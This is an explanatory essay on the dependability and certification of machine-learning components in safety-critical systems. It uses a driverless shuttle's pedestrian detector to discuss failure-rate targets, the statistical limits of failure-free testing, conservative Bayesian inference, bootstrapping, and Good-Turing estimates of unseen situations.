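# Safety engineering for rare and unforeseen events in AI systems: what dependability methods and certification can assure

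## What safety engineering promises and what a learned component changes

Safety engineering tries to keep machines from harming people, and to show before a machine enters service that dangerous failures will be very rare. It developed around mines, steam engines and railways, and later around aircraft and nuclear plants. Commercial aviation is the best example of its success. Based on the 2022 figures in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person who took one jet flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers are now putting machine learning into cars, aircraft and medical devices. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas an ordinary component gets it from a programmer who wrote it out. Much of the method behind aviation's safety record depends on a programmer having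 written out the behaviour.

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It includes reliability (continued correct service), availability (readiness to provide that service), safety (no catastrophic consequences) and a few related properties. The word "justifiably" matters because a machine can be safe without anyone having good grounds to say so. Assurance is the work of supplying those grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take it to mean justifying a claim that failures will stay below a stated bound. On their account, making an AI system more reliable is not in itself assurance.

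### Faults, errors and failures

A driverless shuttle in a town centre might detect pedestrians using cameras and a neural network trained on street images. The detector's output goes into a map of nearby objects, which the planning software uses to steer and brake. If the training images showed hardly anyone behind a large open umbrella, the resulting gap in what the network learned is a fault. Avižienis and colleagues would call this fault dormant on dry days, when it has no effect. If somebody steps off the kerb behind an umbrella on a wet day, the detector may miss them, leaving the map showing an empty road. That wrong internal state is an error. If the shuttle then drives into the person, the error has led to a failure, which is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

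Many errors never lead to a failure. The detector may find the person in the next camera frame, or the person may step back. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. The team that built the detector would call the missed person a failure, while the team that built the shuttle would call it a fault in one of their parts.

Faults come from two quite different places. Hardware wears out, so a camera connector corrodes or a chip dies. Such random hardware faults strike individual units at different times, which lets engineers measure a rate across many units, and a spare camera will usually still be working when the main one breaks. A design fault is a mistake in the plan, and every copy has it from the first day. Two shuttles with the same network will miss the same umbrella, and so will a spare copy of the network in the same shuttle.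 Nor does the fault have a failure rate of its own. It causes trouble as often as the world supplies the input that triggers it, so here the rate depends on the town's weather as much as on the software. Gaps in a learned component belong with the design faults. (Malicious faults, which somebody introduces in order to cause harm, form a separate class in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues.)

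Bloomfield and Rushby describe three classic strategies for dealing with faults and failures. Fault avoidance means keeping faults out of the system, so the shuttle's makers look for the umbrella gap and close it before anyone rides. Sometimes they can do this by changing the plan. For example, a shuttle on its own isolated track would not need a sophisticated AI perception system. Fault tolerance means accepting that faults remain and catching the errors before they do harm, for example with a separate device that brakes when something solid is close ahead. Failure management and resilience assume that some failures will still happen. Designers try to make these failures safe, as when a defective train comes to a halt, and the operator then recovers, investigates and repairs.

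Aircraft makers rely on avoidance first. Bloomfield and Rushby think avoidance cannot be the main strategy for machine learning, because it requires an understanding of the component that nobody currently has, so they rely mostly on tolerance. Other researchers seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that in practice there is a spectrum between the two positions. They also concede that tolerance is difficult because a guard that checks whether the shuttle is about to hit someone has to know where people are, and finding people is usually the task that required machine learning.

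### How rare is rare enough

"Very rare" needs a number and a unit. For systems that work continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. A nuclear shutdown system may sit idle for months and then have to act once, so they count its failures per demand. Road statistics are usually given per mile. Converting between these units requires knowing how people will use the machine. If somebody steps in front of the shuttle once every ten hours, and it fails to stop on one such occasion in a million, it hits people at a rate of 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a crowded market with ten such occasions an hour, the same shuttle running the same software would hit people at a hundred times that rate.

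The best-known target is for aircraft, where a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for aircraft makers, describes the target's history. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

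The number is therefore less exact than it is often taken to be, and it applies to each catastrophic condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. (Less severe conditions have higher limits, about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.) The FAA does not treat the number as an accident-rate goal, and meeting it is not enough for approval. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The probability calculation is meant only for hazards that engineers can control statistically. The agency relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process, to find and correct mistakes in requirements and design.

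Road vehicles have no agreed equivalent. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would mean about one per billion miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (they round it up to 10⁻⁷). They doubt that the public would accept this, and cite Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who noted that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and said that even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. If driverless cars have to be a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers, the target is as strict as the aircraft figure or stricter. That target is a guess about public opinion, not a derivation, but it shows why people keep bringing aviation numbers into discussions of cars.

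### From hazard to safety case

No feasible amount of test driving can confirm rates that low, so engineers base their confidence on how they designed and built the system. The classical sequence, as Bloomfield and Rushby set it out, begins with a search for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One hazard for the shuttle is that it keeps moving while a person is in its path. For each function, analysts ask what happens if its output is late, wrong or absent. They also look for hazards that arise from interactions among parts that all work as intended, since many of the worst recent accidents happened that way.

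The engineers derive a requirement from each hazard. It describes what must be true in the world, such as that the shuttle shall stop before it reaches any person in its path. From this they derive requirements for the parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has a typical one, that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. The engineers then write a specification, which defines the behaviour of each component, and design an architecture that keeps the critical components few, simple and separate from the rest. Programmers then build to the specification.

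To verify a system, engineers must show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specification, and that anything else in the implementation is harmless (a software library, for instance, usually includes functions that are not in the specification). If they find a new hazard along the way, they go back and revise. The result is a safety case, a structured argument in which a top claim such as "the shuttle strikes a person less than once in so many hours" rests on smaller claims, which are supported by evidence. A reviewer should be able to trace any piece of software back to the hazard it is meant to control. A good safety case gives strong reasons to think that few faults remain, and a modest amount of testing can then add to that confidence.

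When a system includes a neural network, engineers can still do most of the hazard search, because they can ask what a late detection would do without knowing how the detector works. The sequence fails at the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian is. Nobody has written one, and perhaps nobody can, since rules seem to capture such human categories only in part and examples have to cover the rest. Partial rules still have some use. If a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests, software can reject any taller detection. But such a filter only removes false alarms and cannot find a pedestrian the detector has missed, such as one behind an umbrella.

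Salay and Czarnecki reject using the training set as a substitute for the missing specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, including the endless number that nobody has recorded. The training set contains only recorded examples, which may not represent real street conditions, and dangerous situations are often the rarest among them. Fitting these examples also does not verify the network, because training is designed to produce that fit, as far as the learning method allows.

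Reviewers also cannot inspect a network's internals for faulty logic. A network may have millions or billions of numerical weights, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that a reviewer could check. The demand that everything beyond the requirements be harmless is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell which weights serve the requirements and which are surplus.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, still apply when a component lacks a specification or readable internals. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a component has no specification but people can read its internals, 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but people can't read its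 internals, the figures are 26 percent for verification and 97 percent for testing. These percentages don't measure safety, and some methods surely matter more than others. Still, the shuttle's detector lacks both a specification and readable internals, so it can hardly do better than a component that lacks only one.

That leaves measured performance, which falls far short of safety requirements. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because a wrong label on one photograph is an error in the technical sense but not yet a failure, and the shuttle's cameras would record the same person many times before impact. But consecutive frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs, and multiplying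 5 percent by itself for each frame would understate the chance of missing the person in all of them.

### Rare, unforeseen, out of distribution

The hardest situations for a learned component go by several names, and writers often use them interchangeably. Three of them need keeping apart.

A rare event seldom occurs, but people can describe it in advance. One example is a person lying in the road at a shuttle stop. The shuttle's developers foresaw this, staged it with volunteers, and included the pictures in the training set in about the proportion they expect on the route.

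An unforeseen event is one that nobody listed when designing and testing the system, and it can be common. Suppose that every school morning a crossing attendant stops traffic, including an automated shuttle, then steps back to the kerb to fetch a second group of children and expects the vehicles to keep waiting. The training images were taken on this street at this hour, so they include the attendant, correctly labelled as a pedestrian. The detector works perfectly, but the shuttle moves off when the road ahead is briefly clear because no one specified that it must keep waiting.

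An out-of-distribution input comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Suppose the developers trained the detector on daytime images, and the operator then extends the service into the evening. Darkness is neither rare nor unforeseen, since it falls every day and the operator planned for it, but the evening images differ systematically from the training images in brightness and contrast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the same day-to-night example to illustrate covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), does not, so the correct label for a person photographed at night is still "person".

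An event can be rare, new to the designers and new to the data all at once. Electric scooters were all three when they first appeared on pavements, though they were rare only for a short while. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) uses them as an example of an "edge case", a term for which it finds no unified definition and which it applies to anything "novel or rare". *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and groups new classes of object, gradual drift, broken sensors and deliberate attacks under "out-of-distribution".

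Some of this confusion comes from the concept of "out-of-distribution" itself. A distribution describes a whole population of pictures, but the shuttle has to deal with one picture at a time. A photograph of a blizzard could be a very unlikely draw from the training distribution or an ordinary draw from another, and it is impossible to tell which from the photograph alone. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications, because any finite training set is incomplete, and proposes classifying inputs by how well trained models perform on them. That is practical, but it comes close to defining an out-of-distribution input as one the model gets wrong.

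Hodge and colleagues add a boundary that engineers can write down, the operational design domain, which states the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which a system is meant to work. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it. But the model may not have learned the rare sign if it had only a handful of training images, so staying within the domain doesn't guarantee that the model can handle what it encounters.

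The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Developers can stage or simulate a rare event once they have thought of it, but they still have to find out how often it happens. Nobody can write a test for an unforeseen event, although one may occur by chance in ordinary driving. For an out-of-distribution input, developers can no longer rely on the error rate they measured on familiar images.

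Anyone who has to approve the shuttle still needs to know whether safety engineering can justify a limit on how often the shuttle will fail by accident in all three kinds of situation, and whether that limit would hold if someone tried to make the shuttle fail.

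## How much failure-free operation can show

The simplest evidence that a machine rarely fails is a long run without failures. Suppose it fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on earlier trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians commonly reject values of p that would give such a run a probability below 5 percent, so the upper limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is nearly exp(−pn), and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so this limit is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

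The 95 percent confidence means that a machine with a failure probability above 3/n per trial would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that a machine that passed has a 95 percent probability of being good, because if nearly all the machines tested were bad, most of those that passed would be bad too. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

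Hours of operation can be treated like trials. To support a limit of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the shuttle would need to run for 30 million hours without hitting anyone, which is about 3,400 years for one vehicle running day and night. Supporting the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a hundred times longer.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites this result. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance in service, but this exposes the public to the risk that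 the test was supposed to rule out. Even then, the test would only show that the cars match an average human driver, and a target a hundred times stricter would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

### Testing and repairing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who ran several copies side by side until one of them failed could expect to wait this long:

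| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even if a test did produce one failure, an estimate based on that single event would be very rough.

In practice, testers repair a program when it fails and then continue testing. A reliability growth model projects the trend in the failure record of the successive versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly a factor of four per bug. At ten inputs a second, the target is equivalent to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend would reach after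 23 repairs. But testers can repair a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one. Across the six programs, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, assuming the trend holds perfectly at failure rates far below any in the data.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that faults causing frequent failures tend to show up early, so testers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no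 limit to how bad that fault may be.

Systems that seldom have to act are easier to validate by testing. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 under which no one could assume fewer than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for safety-critical software, a figure that 30,000 failure-free demands would support. Some readers took such numbers as a general limit. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), rejects this reading because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. By then, faster computers had made huge numbers of simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment reproduces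 real conditions and judges each result correctly.

### The odds of surviving as long again

The 3/n bound limits a failure rate, but a regulator usually wants to know the probability that a program will run for another m hours without failing, given that it has already done so for n hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this using Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates before the test) and updates it with the test results.

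An observer with no idea of the failure rate might treat every rate as equally believable. After n hours without failure, the observer multiplies the weight of each rate q by exp(−qn), the probability of surviving n hours at that rate. Averaging the probability of surviving m more hours over these weights gives n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can expect another 1,000 with a probability of only one half, and another 10,000 with a probability of about 1 in 11. To be 95 percent sure of the next 1,000, they would need 19,000 failure-free hours first.

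Littlewood and Strigini accept that this way of representing ignorance can be disputed, but they argue that no other way would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In their example, an observer can conclude after a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they believed roughly the same thing before the test.

### What knowledge of the design adds

Before an airliner is tested, its safety case already gives reasons to think that few faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby express that confidence as a probability that the system contains no critical fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue in a 2011 article that good development practice supports a "probability of perfection", because careful review might well find every fault in a simple program. Nobody knows how to convert a list of completed reviews into a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹, so good practice is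 not evidence for any particular rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes a prediction out of that probability. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) derive the version used here in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Let c be the probability, before any testing, that the system is fault-free, in the sense that no fault in it could ever violate its safety requirements. Such a system passes every test. With probability 1 − c the system does have faults and fails at some rate q per hour. It then gets through n hours with probability exp(−qn), and through n + m hours with probability exp(−q(n + m)). Dividing the overall probability of surviving n + m hours by that of surviving n gives the chance of m more clean hours after n:

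[c + (1 − c) exp(−q(n + m))] / [c + (1 − c) exp(−qn)]

Because q is unknown, an ordinary Bayesian analysis would ask an expert for a probability distribution over its possible values. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but experts in critical software do not get that practice. The method therefore uses the value of q that gives the smallest result. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the probability over several failure rates could not make the result smaller.

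The worst failure rate q is an intermediate one, low enough for a faulty system to pass the test but high enough for it to fail afterwards. If q were very high, the test would almost certainly have exposed any faults, so a system that passed probably has none. If q were near zero, the system would survive the next m hours even with faults. A prior that looks pessimistic can therefore lead to an optimistic conclusion. If an assessor assumes that a faulty system would fail on every demand, a single success is enough to convince them that there are no faults.

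If c = 0.95 and m = 10n, the operator wants ten times as many failure-free hours as the testers have seen, and the worst failure rate is about 0.24/n. A system that fails at this rate has a 78 percent chance of passing the test, so a pass lowers the probability of faults only from 5 percent to about 4 percent. If the faults are there, the system has a 91 percent chance of failing during the next 10n hours. The overall risk of failure is therefore 0.04 × 0.91, or a little under 0.04, and the chance of operating without failure is at least 0.96. The observer who treated every rate alike would have put that chance at 0.09.

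| Prior probability of no faults, c | At least this chance of n more hours | At least this chance of 10n more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the effect as a tenfold multiplier on testing, which slightly overstates what testing adds. A fault-free system never fails, so 95 percent confidence that the system is fault-free (c = 0.95) guarantees a 95 percent chance of survival over any period, even before testing. The n clean hours add only about one percentage point. Bishop and colleagues also say in their 2022 paper that confidence in a future much longer than the observed past has to come mostly from prior knowledge.

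### Where could c come from for a neural network?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for c. Verifiers may know from experience what share of faults their methods catch, or a developer may have made a series of similar products that all proved fault-free. Such a track record builds slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 0.95 takes 18 successes, and only long operation can confirm each one.

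Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty, because their developers have measured their errors. If a pedestrian detector misses people in its own test set, nobody can claim that it might be faultless, so c is 0 and the formula guarantees nothing. Even a charitable c of 1 percent guarantees only an 18 percent chance of running as long again without failure. That is worse than the ignorant observer's even odds because the method always assumes the least favourable failure rate.

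An assessor could instead apply c to the whole vehicle. A shuttle with an imperfect detector would still be fault-free, in the sense that matters here, if something else caught every dangerous mistake. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a heavy truck in an open mine or a crane in a factory. There a simple monitor that brakes for obstacles may be all the protection needed, and engineers could check it thoroughly. They do not claim it for cars on public roads, where danger is harder to recognise and passengers also expect to arrive on time. The town shuttle lies somewhere in between. It is slow and keeps to one route, but the obstacles that matter most are people. (The argument also needs a monitor that does not miss the same people as the detector, which is a matter for experiment.)

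The other option is to claim a very low failure rate rather than zero. If the rate is so low that a failure during the planned period is very unlikely, the system will behave almost as if it were fault-free, and the formula still roughly holds. Bishop and colleagues work through an example in which a decision maker is 80 percent confident, before road testing, that a car will cause no more than one accident per 10⁸ kilometres. With that prior, there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding mishaps over three times as much driving as has already been done. One test car could run for a month, then three cars for the next month, then nine for the month after.

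But it is hard to see what would justify the 80 percent. Road tests alone would need about 160 million accident-free kilometres to give that much confidence, so it would have to rest on simulators, laboratories and closed tracks, and on somebody's judgement of how well these represent the street. Such a belief also reduces the mileage required by less than one might hope. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that earlier mileage calculations had ignored everything known before road testing, and used conservative Bayesian inference to include it. For Kalra and Paddock's target, Bishop and colleagues report that, under this type of analysis, an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target still needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million.

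Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume that the classifiers they study cannot be perfect. They set a lower bound above zero on the failure probability, citing benchmarks on which the best pedestrian detectors still made mistakes, and assign the assessor's prior confidence to a small target rate above that bound. This seems the honest way to treat a learned component, though it makes the prior a belief about a rate that nobody has measured.

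### Starting small

When a system enters service, it needs only enough assurance to cover its early operation. An aircraft type may have to be safe for 10⁹ hours in total, but in its first year only a few aircraft fly, perhaps for 10⁵ hours combined. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, given a strong prior, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing are enough to justify that first year of operation. If that year passes without failure, its hours help justify a larger fleet the next year, a process they call bootstrapping.

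Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet can grow in this way. Suppose the prior is strong enough for past operation to support k times as much future operation. If the fleet stays the same size, one failure-free year supports the next k years. A growing fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner. If it grows steadily, one failure-free year supports only the next √(k + 1) − 1 years, or about a year and a half for k = 5. In one of their examples, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the period covered immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5.

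Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, has criticised bootstrapping. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects it when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede. With c = 0.95 and the hours given above, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first year is nearly 4 percent. Spread over 10⁵ hours, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, several hundred times the aircraft target. They argue that bootstrapping is still ethical because the operator shows at each stage that the risk is tolerable, then uses failure-free operation to lower the risk estimate.

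The reply has some force, since the total risk over successive years is bounded. If c is 0.95, the chance that the system will ever fail is at most 5 percent, however long it runs. But that bound is only as reliable as the value of c. Where the prior is weak, as it is for a learned component, the first users and the pedestrians around them, who never chose to ride, are all part of the experiment that is supposed to justify it.

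### Claims to fall back on

Safety claims for approved systems do sometimes turn out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, and ask what follows for the risk of a new system. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure of a claimed limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight, and sure that the true figure is no worse than 10⁻³ if the claim is false. The risk on the next flight is then at most

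0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result is ten thousand times the claimed 10⁻⁹, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt about the claim. Tightening the claim to 10⁻¹² would therefore barely reduce the risk to passengers.

It helps to limit how bad things can be if the main claim is false. Strigini (2025) gives an example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a set of slides from a June 2025 workshop. In the example, 90 percent of newly certified airliner models meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight, and the other 10 percent have a rate of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about 10⁻³ per flight. If the manufacturer could also show that the rate was below 10⁻⁴ even where the main claim failed, the risk would drop to about 10⁻⁵. Regulators like to see such backup arguments, and Strigini thinks they are right, although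 the arguments look superfluous to anyone who fully believes the main claim.

A fallback failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight helps in the early period, when bootstrapping is most exposed to criticism. It adds little after about 10,000 flights, because after n flights without failure, rates much above 1/n are already hard to believe.

Fallback claims suit learned components because the claims can be modest. The shuttle's makers might claim that, at walking pace and with a separate obstacle brake, it hits at most one person in 10,000 who step in front of it. About 30,000 staged encounters without a collision would support that claim with 95 percent confidence, which is a lot of work but possible. But the fallback has to hold when the main claim has failed, so the makers would have to stage encounters in conditions where they did not expect failure.

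### When something does fail

If an assessor has claimed only a prior probability c that the system is fault-free, a single failure removes the guarantee, because it proves that the system has a fault and the worst case is then a system that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that confidence can recover only if the assessor had also given some prior probability to the system being very reliable but not perfect. To promise 46 further successes with 99 percent probability, an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A more cautious assessor, who commits to only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861 in one of their examples. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

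The kind of failure also matters. In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car proceed or to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed one also records which mistake it made. As long as there are no failures, both logs support the same claims.

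After one failure, the coarse and detailed logs no longer support the same conclusion. If the monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, fails once and then works correctly again, an assessor with the coarse log needs about 10¹⁰ further successes to return to 95 percent confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and who assumes beforehand that neither type can be rarer than some tiny minimum, needs about 10¹³. Without that assumption, no number of further successes is enough. This is because an assessor with the detailed log can suspect that a good monitor would almost never make this particular mistake, so that even one instance points to a bad monitor. The coarse log hides that possibility, so an assessor who uses it and takes the worst case over all priors may believe they are being cautious and still claim far too much confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the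 result for every combination of failure types that fits the coarse log and using the lowest.

### The future has to resemble the past

Every calculation so far assumes that past and future hours of operation are samples from the same distribution. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this assumption needs justification, because software can slowly accumulate bad internal states, operators install updates, and attackers find new ways in. Bishop and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, add that the mix of situations must stay the same. Driving in summer doesn't represent driving in winter, and one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will later operate. They think the assumption may hold for machines in mines and factories, whose owners avoid changing anything. For cars on public roads, which makers keep upgrading, it holds only for the short periods between upgrades, unless the makers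 can show that each change leaves the car at least as safe as before.

Even in a world that does not change, failure-free hours may be weaker evidence than they seem, because conditions persist and one hour without failure tends to follow another. Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether successive decisions are independent. They found that confidence first rose with failure-free operation and then, after enough of it, fell towards zero. A very long run without failure is consistent with a good system, but also with a poor system in a long period of benign conditions, and an assessor who assumes the worst case comes to favour the second explanation.

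The main advantage of a fault-free program is that it remains fault-free when some situations become more common and others less, as long as the range of situations is the same. A measured failure rate applies only to the mix of situations in which it was measured, and for a learned component that rate is usually the only evidence available. If twenty shuttles run twelve hours a day through a dry four-month summer without hitting anyone, they accumulate nearly 30,000 collision-free hours. By the 3/n rule, these hours support an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour in dry summers, but the shuttles may never have encountered a pedestrian behind an open umbrella.

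## What statistics and learning theory say about situations never sampled

The umbrella is one situation missing from the shuttles' summer records, and there must be others nobody has thought of. The records contain evidence about how often a situation missing from them will occur, though they cannot show what those situations are. The method for estimating that frequency goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

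### Counting the types seen once

Suppose the operator has logged 100,000 street scenes and sorted them into types, and 500 of the types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of scenes, which here is 500/100,000, or one in 200.

To see why this works, take any scene out of the log and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new only if no other scene shared its type, which is true of exactly 500 scenes. So 500 of the 100,000 would have come as a surprise, and the next scene should have about the same chance, provided it comes from the same distribution. (A log of dry summers gives the chance of new types in dry summers.)

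*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate at about 0.62/n for n observations. For 100,000 scenes, that means a typical error of √(0.62/100,000), or about 0.0025, so in the worst case the true chance could easily be one in 130 or one in 400. The estimate is accurate enough to tell whether a log is nearly complete, but it is still subject to the limits on testing. If the operator fixed the list of types and then logged n more scenes without finding a new one, the 3/n rule would limit the chance of a new type just as it limits a failure rate.

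### What counts as a type

The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts the scenes. With a few broad types such as "pedestrian crossing", every type will occur many times and the estimate will be zero. If the types also specify each person's clothing, what they are carrying and the angle of the sun, every scene will be unique and the estimate will be one. Ideally, two scenes would share a type only if the detector handled them alike, but nobody knows in advance which differences matter to a neural network.

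Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on real data and extend the idea from types never seen to types seen fewer than some minimum number of times. They sorted 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then split these by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 44 types and then 78. The under-represented share rose with each split, although the recordings stayed the same. In a second set of sensor recordings, divided even more finely, about 95 percent of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

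Pal and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The evidence for this is weak, because they chose how finely to divide the data, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave few in each. They also estimated each type's probability from its share of the sample, which assigns zero probability to any type that never occurred.

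Good-Turing also doesn't account for harm. The next unseen type could be a new design of litter bin or a child lying on a skateboard. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its risk (in their example a fall counts 1.0 and walking 0.2), but nobody can assign a weight to a type nobody has seen. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) partly avoids this problem with a version that counts only "interesting" items. If reviewers judged 20 of the 500 scenes seen only once to be dangerous, the chance that the next scene is both new and dangerous would be about 20/100,000, or one in 5,000. The reviewers only have to recognise danger when they see it, but they still would not know how bad the worst unseen scene might be.

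### Many rare surprises

Situations that are each very rare can be common in total if there are enough of them. Distributions with this property are heavy-tailed, and they are a serious problem for anyone trying to make a system safe by fixing failures as they appear. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Both cars drive a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every problem they found.

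| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the total would not reveal which kind of world the engineers are in. The Good-Turing estimate would. In the first case almost no kind of surprise would occur exactly once, while in the second about 990 would, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero for one car and about 99 percent for the other. (This only works if the engineers wait until the end of the test to make repairs, because a repaired fault cannot show up a second time.)

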